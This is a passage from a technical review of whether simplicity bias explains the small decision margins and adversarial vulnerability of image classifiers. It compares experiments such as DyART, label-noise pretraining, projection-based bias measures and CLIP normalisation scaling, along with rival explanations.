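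Brooks, Davel and Mouton (2025), in *Does simple trump complex?*, added DyART's components to the simpler loss one at a time. They trained a VGG-16 network on CIFAR-10 and tested it with two attacks at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The first is an improved form of PGD. The second, AutoAttack, combines that attack with three others and counts an image as robust only if all four fail. For each method, these are the results of the version that did best against the first attack:

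| Training | Unperturbed accuracy | Improved PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Simple margin loss | 87.4% | 14.3% | 0% |
| Same, after a period of ordinary training | 86.4% | 27.6% | 0% |
| Same, with heavier weight on small margins | 83.6% | 49.3% | 0.1% |
| Simple loss with a more accurate margin estimate | 85.2% | 5.4% | 0% |
| DyART | 72.8% | 33.5% | 33.2% |

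The network in the fourth row appeared to withstand attacks on nearly half the images but actually withstood them on almost none. Any robustness result based on one attack may be similarly overstated.

Brooks and colleagues suspect that DyART succeeded because it correctly calculates how the weights affect the margin. If the simpler loss treats the slope as fixed, doubling every score doubles the estimated margin without moving the boundary. Training may therefore inflate the scores instead of pushing the boundary away. Inflated scores could also explain the gap between the attacks, because the gradient of cross-entropy shrinks as scores grow, which weakens an attack that follows it. A more accurate estimate of the distance does not fix the problem if the weight updates are still wrong, which is consistent with the fifth row.

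DyART's improvement in robustness came with a drop of 16 percentage points in accuracy on unperturbed images. The comparison measured accuracy under attack but not which features the networks used, so the improvement could have come from new features or from better use of the old ones.

DyART would be worth trying on LMS-5. If the boundary is at x₁ = 0, DyART pushes the part nearest a positive example at 0.1 towards the negative side, and the part nearest a negative example at −0.1 towards the positive side. The two examples lie in different slabs, so the boundary can move away from both only by bending with the slab coordinates. Ordinary training gives almost no such push once the linear coordinate classifies everything correctly. DyART also begins with a period of ordinary training and ignores misclassified examples, which might avoid the collapse seen in adversarial training on AdvMS-(5,7).

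### Starting from different weights

If the bias arises early in training, a better starting point might avoid it. Shah and colleagues started some networks from weights already trained on the slabs alone, which helped only partly. A network that has already learned complex features can therefore lose some of its reliance on them once an easier feature becomes available. Changing the scale of random starting weights did not help.

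The scale of the starting weights mattered more in Vasudeva and colleagues' task with 50 binary inputs. They retrained the last layer to predict the complex rule and measured the correlation between its predictions and the true values. For networks trained with SGD, reducing the starting weights tenfold raised this correlation from 0.51 to 0.79. With Adam, it was 0.87 at both scales. Unlike the linear coordinate of LMS-5, the simple input in this task is wrong 10% of the time, so learning the complex rule can improve accuracy from any starting point.

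Slab-trained weights and finer class labels both require knowing the complex features in advance. In *Impact of Label Noise on Learning Complex Features*, Vashisht, Kumar and colleagues (2024) tried a method that works without this knowledge. They flipped 10% of the training labels at random, trained a network on the noisy labels, and then continued training with the correct ones. No simple rule fits the flipped labels, so the network has to form a complicated boundary first. They hoped it would keep some of that complexity.

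Their slab data had four coordinates, one linear and three with increasing numbers of slabs, and a random rotation. They then shuffled one feature at a time across the test examples:

| Training | Linear feature shuffled | Second feature shuffled | Third feature shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 50.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Flipped labels first | 64.2% | 91.6% | 97.1% |
| Label smoothing | 75.0% | 92.9% | 91.5% |

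About half the shuffled values still indicate the right class, so an accuracy of 64.2% means that the network correctly classified about 28% of the examples whose linear value indicated the wrong class. With label smoothing, it correctly classified about half of them.

Label smoothing replaces the labels 0 and 1 with less certain ones, here 0.1 and 0.9. The loss is lowest when the score difference between the classes is about 2.2, so smoothing limits large scores much as spectral decoupling does. Label smoothing provides the most direct evidence that limiting scores can make a network use slab features, even though a network could minimize the new loss with the linear coordinate alone.

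Vashisht and colleagues did not measure margins, and using more features might not have widened them here. To fit flipped labels, a network has to place small regions of the wrong class around individual examples, which brings the boundary close to many points, as in the random-label experiments of Arpit and colleagues. If traces of those regions remain after the second stage of training, the network could use more features and still be easier to attack. The dataset is well suited to checking this because its linear feature has no gap between the classes. A network that uses only that feature has a margin of practically zero, so any real improvement should be easy to detect.

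The effect mostly disappeared on images. On MNIST-CIFAR, shuffling the digits reduced accuracy to 50.9% after ordinary training and 51.4% after training on flipped labels. When Vashisht and colleagues replaced the photographs with pictures of clothing, the networks became more sensitive to the clothing, but accuracy with shuffled digits rose by only one point. These networks had ten units per hidden layer, which may be too few to learn much about photographs. On Waterbirds, accuracy rose from 38.5% to 44.1% when the background conflicted with the bird, and fell from 85.2% to 78.1% when the two matched.

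Addepalli and colleagues proposed feature reconstruction in 2023 to improve accuracy on shifted data. It adds a training penalty if the features in the last hidden layer cannot be reconstructed from the network's outputs. This discourages the last layer from discarding features that earlier layers have learned, but it doesn't guarantee that the earlier layers learn the complex features. For example, if every unit in the last hidden layer copies the linear coordinate, the output is enough to reconstruct them all, so the penalty is close to zero.

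## Judging whether the explanation holds for classifiers of real images

An experimenter can list the features of LMS-5 and calculate the widest possible margin, but nobody can do this for photographs. To show that simplicity bias gives an image classifier a small margin, researchers would have to show three things about the same network: it does not use complex features that it could learn, its boundary is close to the images along the features it does use, and the boundary moves farther from the images when the network uses more features. So far, studies have tested these claims on different networks and defined features differently.

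### Networks that depend on a few directions

In full, the projection-based definition by Morwani and colleagues is as follows. Let P be the projection of a d-dimensional input onto k directions, with k much smaller than d, and let P⊥ be the projection onto all the other directions. A network has simplicity bias if some P meets two conditions:

- For two random inputs x and x′, the network gives the mixed input Px + P⊥x′ the same label as x with probability at least 1 − ε₁.
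- A second network trained only on P⊥x has an accuracy within ε₂ of the first network's.

Both ε₁ and ε₂ must be small. The mixing test is like randomising S^c, but with directions instead of coordinates. The second network serves the same purpose as the control that retrains without S.

Morwani and colleagues proved that very wide networks meet this definition with k = 1 on a broad family of synthetic data. As in LMS-5, the coordinates are independent given the label, and one of them separates the classes with a single threshold and a half-gap γ. On every other coordinate, negative examples can take the value 0 and positive examples can take both −1 and +1, so one threshold is not enough. The network has one hidden layer of infinitely many ReLU units with offsets. If gradient flow converges, it converges to a function proportional to

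ReLU(γx₁ + 1) − ReLU(1 − γx₁)

This function depends only on the first coordinate, no matter how many others also predict the label. Unlike the LSN theorem, the result covers unlimited training and a network that has the offsets it would need for a boundary with a wider margin. The function has the largest normalised output margin, but its input margin is only γ.

The theorem requires the simple feature's half-gap, γ, to be at least 1, while the half-gap on any other coordinate is at most 0.5, so the simple feature is at least twice as hard to perturb as any complex one. LMS-5 does not meet this requirement, because its linear half-gap would reach only 0.31 even if all its coordinates were scaled up as far as the other conditions allow. Ignoring the complex features can still lose most of the available margin if there are many of them. With γ = 1 and 49 complex features with half-gaps close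 to 0.5, the best margin is about 3.6, compared with 1 for the simple feature alone.

For real images, Morwani and colleagues applied the definition to the 2,048 features of their frozen ResNet-50. They took P from the first layer's weights, as in OrthoP. Imagenette, which appears in the table, is a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

| Dataset | Directions in P | Answers changed by swapping the rest | Accuracy | Accuracy of a network trained without P |
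|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette, two classes | 1 | 6.4% | 93.4% | 91.4% |
| Imagenette, ten classes | 10 | 12.0% | 79.7% | 71.9% |
| Waterbirds | 3 | 6.8% | 90.3% | 89.9% |
| ImageNet | 150 | 13.1% | 72.0% | 69.6% |

On ImageNet, 150 directions determined 87% of one network's answers, and a second network that could not use those directions was only 2.4 percentage points less accurate. The first network therefore left a lot of useful information unused.

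The small number of directions is less surprising for two classes, because any linear two-class classifier depends on exactly one. A linear classifier for ImageNet's 1,000 classes could depend on 999, so 150 is more informative. The networks also responded somewhat to the other directions, and swapping those changed the scores by 25% of their original size on Waterbirds and 16% on ImageNet. The reliance on a few directions was weaker still in networks whose weights barely moved during training. For those networks, P had six directions on Waterbirds, and swapping the rest changed 21% of the answers.

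A more serious problem is that one direction among the 2,048 features can combine many visual cues. Suppose the frozen network converted each LMS-5 input into its 50 signed distances. A final classifier that summed these distances would depend on a single direction. If that direction were removed, one could still classify about 92% of examples correctly from what remained of the linear coordinate. The final classifier nearly meets the definition of simplicity bias with k = 1, yet it uses every feature and has the widest possible margin. The ImageNet result is therefore good evidence that the last stage of a classifier leaves information unused, but little evidence about the margin in pixels.

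### Distances along chosen directions

Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, measured distances in the input itself. They confined an attack to a chosen set of directions and recorded how far each example had to move before its predicted class changed. They mostly reported medians, so their results describe typical distances rather than the margin.

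One of their synthetic experiments closely resembles those of Shah and colleagues. Each input had 100 dimensions, randomly rotated. One coordinate was ε for positive examples and −ε for negative ones. On a second coordinate, the classes alternated over 12 positions spaced 10 apart, and the rest was noise. When ε was below 0.2, the network relied on the alternating coordinate, where half the gap between neighboring classes is 5. When ε rose above 0.5, the network abruptly switched to a straight boundary on the simpler first coordinate alone, even though half the gap there was only about a tenth as large. A slight increase in ε was therefore enough to replace a boundary with a much wider margin. The network had already learned the alternating coordinate at smaller values of ε, so difficulty in learning it cannot explain the switch.

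Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues divided images into spatial frequencies, from coarse patterns to fine detail. On MNIST and ImageNet, the classifier's boundary was close to the images along low frequencies and far away along high ones. On CIFAR-10, the distances were more even. To test whether the data caused this pattern, they swapped the low and high frequencies in every image and retrained. On MNIST and ImageNet, the short distances largely moved to the high frequencies. The boundary is therefore close along directions that contain information about the label, as the simplicity-bias explanation requires.

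The CIFAR-10 results fit the explanation less well. A network trained on images filtered to remove fine detail was only about three percentage points less accurate on the original images than a network trained on those originals, so coarse patterns were nearly sufficient. Yet the network trained on the originals classified only 27.5% of the filtered images correctly, so it also depended heavily on fine detail. If coarse patterns are the simple features, as in the measure used by Chang and colleagues, this network did not rely on simple features alone. It may have learned the fine detail because doing so added about three points of accuracy.

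Adversarial training increased the distances to the boundary most at high frequencies, even though the training perturbations were mostly low-frequency. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues concluded that, on CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network did not use fine-detail features that the ordinary network used. Its boundary moved away from the images while it used fewer features, whereas on LMS-5 using fewer features would move the boundary closer.

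More recent measurements also count against dependence on a single direction. For each of 100 test images, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, searched for the shortest perturbation that changed a CIFAR-10 network's answer, then for the shortest one at right angles to it, and so on for up to 50 directions. The distance to the decision boundary grew slowly and smoothly from one direction to the next, and the boundary was usually also close in the directions between them. For the ordinary network, even the perturbation in the 50th direction was not noticeable.

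A network that used only the linear coordinate of LMS-5 would have one such direction, because no perturbation at right angles to it could reach the boundary. A linear classifier for ten classes would have at most nine. The networks that Paiton and colleagues studied must therefore respond to many directions in pixel space. They could still rely on one visual feature, since an attacker can alter a shape or a texture in many ways. Testing whether they do would require matching the 50 directions to recognisable features, which Paiton and colleagues did not do.

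### Adjusting the bias in pretrained models

Chang and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on whether weaker simplicity bias improves robustness. They took three CLIP models, which OpenAI had trained to match pictures with text, and fine-tuned their image encoders on CIFAR-10. In the ViT-B/16 transformer, they multiplied the scale of every normalisation layer by a constant. Constants above 1 lowered the ratio of coarse to fine sensitivity, their measure of the bias.

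The researchers then ran four gradient attacks with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03. FGSM takes a single gradient step, while BIM, PGD and MI-FGSM take several. A fifth attack, Pixle, rearranges pixels and uses the resulting changes in the classifier's scores instead of gradients.

| Scale factor | Coarse-to-fine ratio | Unperturbed accuracy | FGSM | PGD | MI-FGSM | BIM | Pixle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
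| 0.9 | 3.31 | 98.0% | 46.2% | 17.3% | 13.5% | 80.4% | 90.6% |
| 1.0 | 3.18 | 98.1% | 49.4% | 21.7% | 16.7% | 83.2% | 92.6% |
| 1.2 | 2.77 | 97.9% | 44.3% | 22.6% | 15.3% | 85.6% | 91.5% |
| 1.5 | 2.64 | 97.7% | 50.8% | 32.5% | 20.9% | 87.5% | 90.6% |

Multiplying the scale by 1.5 raised accuracy by 11 percentage points under PGD but by only one under FGSM, and lowered it by two under Pixle.

For the two ResNets, Chang and colleagues could strengthen the bias but not weaken it. They strengthened it by replacing ReLU with a smoother function. At the strongest setting tested, ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 41.2% to 26.6% under PGD and from 15.6% to 3.6% under Pixle. ResNet-101's fell from 33.9% to 22.7% under PGD and from 17.9% to 12.2% under Pixle. But the decline did not follow the measured bias closely. Between two neighbouring settings, ResNet-101 lost 13 points under PGD even though the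 ratio fell slightly, from 0.64 to 0.58. Chang and colleagues suspect a numerical problem in the ratio at the second of these settings.

The gradient attacks also appear to have been weak. BIM takes repeated gradient steps where FGSM takes one, so it should normally do more damage within the same budget, but it left accuracy above 80% where FGSM left about 50%. On ResNet-101, PGD perturbations computed on ResNet-50 left 55.3% accuracy, while BIM with full access to ResNet-101 left 90.3%. PGD itself probably fell well short of the worst case. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) reports that 100 steps of PGD at 8/255, or about 0.031, reduced the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10 to 0.7%. There is no obvious reason for an ordinarily fine-tuned CLIP model to keep 20% or 30%.

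The ViT's improvement could therefore come from less useful gradients, without any change in the boundary. Larger normalisation scales can push attention weights close to 0 or 1, where gradients nearly vanish, and can inflate the scores, which weakens attacks on the logistic loss. The factor of 1.5 made the output 18% more sensitive to coarse patterns and 42% more sensitive to fine detail. Unless the gaps between scores grew by more than that, the boundary may have moved closer to the images.

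The Pixle results do not establish whether weaker gradients explain the gain. Pixle uses no gradients, but it also changes the image differently from the other attacks, since moving a pixel can change its value by far more than 0.03. It also left the ViT above 90% at every setting, so there was little room to detect an improvement. A better check would be to compute perturbations on the unmodified ViT and test them on the one with a factor of 1.5. If they worked about as well on both, weaker gradients would probably explain the gain. AutoAttack, which exposed the false robustness of the simple margin losses described earlier, would be a second check.

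Even a real improvement would not show that the network had started to use more features. Chang and colleagues measured sensitivity to frequencies, and a network can respond more to fine detail without learning a new way to recognise an object.

### Simple and fragile are different properties

Simplicity helps determine which feature a network learns, but the gap between classes along that feature determines how far the decision boundary is from the data. A simple feature can therefore be robust, as the digits in MNIST-CIFAR probably are to ℓ∞ perturbations.

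Features can also be fragile without being simple. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Jammers*, compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The ordinary network correctly classified 5,002 images (10%) that the adversarially trained one got wrong. Removing fine detail from these images lowered the ordinary network's accuracy from 100% to as low as 23.7%. Part of that drop is a selection effect, since the researchers had chosen images that the network originally got right. But the size of the drop suggests that the network often relied on fine detail that adversarial training teaches networks to ignore.

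On another 2,140 images, only the adversarially trained network was right. Removing fine detail let the ordinary network classify up to 31.8% of these correctly, so fine detail had been misleading it. The researchers then transplanted the fine detail of these images onto images that both networks classified correctly. The wrong answer moved with the fine detail in only 0.17% of cases, though it should often have done so if the misleading cue were a simple pattern that works anywhere. The cue apparently worked only in combination with the coarse structure of its own image, which makes it a poor match for a feature that separates classes with a single threshold.

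A preference for simple functions can also be useful on real images. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*, followed a network's output along straight lines between pairs of images and fitted a polynomial to it. They then added a training penalty on

Σ |c_k|·k

where c_k is the coefficient of the polynomial's degree-k term. The penalty favours outputs that change smoothly between images. It raised a small transformer's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 87.8% to 90.8%, and a CLIP model's average accuracy on five shifted versions of ImageNet from 53.7% to 55.3%. They also report that the penalty can fail when simpler features are easier to exploit but generalise less well. Their measure of simplicity concerns how smoothly the output changes, not how many features produce it. A network could use every available feature and still score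 as simple.

### Rival explanations

Several other explanations also predict that small perturbations will fool image classifiers. They differ most clearly on what should move the boundary away:

| Explanation | What should widen the margin |
|---|---|
| Simplicity bias | Using complex features with wide gaps as well |
| Predictive but fragile features in the data | Dropping those features |
| Overlap between features inside the network | Representing fewer features, or separating them better |
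| Irregularities of one trained network | Smoothing them out, without changing the features |
| High input dimension | Fewer input dimensions |
| Too few training examples | More examples |

High dimension alone is the easiest alternative explanation to rule out. Swapping the frequencies of MNIST and ImageNet moved the boundary without changing the number of pixels. The distances that Yang and colleagues measured between CIFAR-10 classes are also large enough for a classifier to withstand ℓ∞ perturbations of about 0.1 on the training images, more than three times the size usually tested. A shortage of examples is harder to exclude, because such a classifier might need far more data to work on new images. Training on increasingly large datasets would help distinguish this explanation from simplicity bias, because more data should do little to widen the margin if the simple feature already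 predicts every label.

Overlap between features makes nearly the opposite prediction from simplicity bias. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) varied how many features a toy model packed into each dimension. Denser packing generally increased vulnerability, because an attacker could change many overlapping features slightly and their effects added up, but vulnerability dipped when the features were arranged in opposite pairs. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) extended the idea to vision transformers, but concluded only that overlap is sufficient for vulnerability, not that it is necessary. If overlap is the main cause, teaching an image classifier more features without giving it more dimensions could narrow its margin.

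The closest competing explanation is the theory of predictive but fragile features, which Ilyas and colleagues proposed in 2019. Crawford and colleagues repeated their main experiment by perturbing CIFAR-10 images until a network assigned them randomly chosen classes, then training a new network on the perturbed images with those apparently wrong labels. The new network classified 62.0% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. The perturbations must therefore have contained features that predict the label on real images. Simplicity bias also predicts this result, because on LMS-5 a perturbation would change the linear coordinate, which predicts the label.

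Not all successful perturbations use such features. Crawford and colleagues trained four more networks that differed from the attacked one only by chance, and measured how much each perturbation changed their average prediction. They scaled this change so that 1 equals the typical difference between real images of the two classes. Perturbations with values near 0 work only on the attacked network, and they call these adversarial bugs. They compared ordinary training with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which looks for weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly.

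| ℓ∞ budget | Accuracy under attack, ordinary / SAM | Successful attacks with a value below 0.1, ordinary / SAM |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% / 79.1% | 64.3% / 27.8% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% / 7.5% | 39.6% / 16.2% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% / 0.7% | 14.5% / 3.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% / 0.6% | 0.2% / 0.2% |

At the smallest budgets, which matter most for the margin, most of the successful attacks on the ordinary network had little effect on the other networks. Shah and colleagues attributed transfer between networks to a shared simplest feature, so perturbations that fail to transfer are poor evidence for that explanation. At 8/255, nearly all successful attacks also changed the other networks' predictions, as expected under both simplicity bias and fragile features.

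Low values at small budgets are not conclusive, however. Suppose two networks use only the linear coordinate of LMS-5, with thresholds at 0.03 and 0. Moving a positive example from 0.1 to 0.02 changes the first network's answer but not the second's, so the attack would look like a bug even though it changes a feature both networks use. Larger perturbations that Crawford and colleagues designed not to transfer provide stronger evidence. Random crops, rotations and colour changes restored the original label in 86% of these cases, compared with 4.5% for ordinary attacks. Networks trained on non-transferring perturbations with the attacker's labels reached no more than about 11% accuracy on real test images.

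The SAM results show that robustness to weak attacks can improve without the features becoming less fragile. Crawford and colleagues estimated the smallest perturbation that manipulates features shared between networks. It averaged 0.013 in ℓ∞ with both ordinary training and SAM, but 0.051 with adversarial training. Any test of simplicity bias that reports only better accuracy under attack, including the CLIP experiment, therefore has to rule out that the improvement came merely from removing bugs.

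To separate simplicity bias from fragile features, a test has to give the network sturdy features and check whether it uses them. Crawford and colleagues came close to such a test. They started with unrelated CIFAR-10 images and altered each one until an adversarially trained network represented it like a chosen target image. The altered images, given their targets' labels, should contain mainly sturdy features that predict the label. Ordinary training on them gave 42.2% accuracy under attack at 3/255, compared with 3.7% for ordinary training on the original data. At 8/255, however, accuracy was only 2.0%, while the adversarially trained network kept 61.6%. Most of the successful attacks manipulated features that other networks shared, so bugs specific to one network were not the main cause.

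Ordinary training apparently still produced a classifier that relied on fragile features, even after an attempt to remove them from the data. Simplicity bias would explain this if the fragile features were easier to learn than the sturdy ones, but the experiment did not compare their complexity. Crawford and colleagues favour another explanation: sturdy features contain useful fragile ones, so it is hard to build a dataset that has the sturdy features without the fragile ones.
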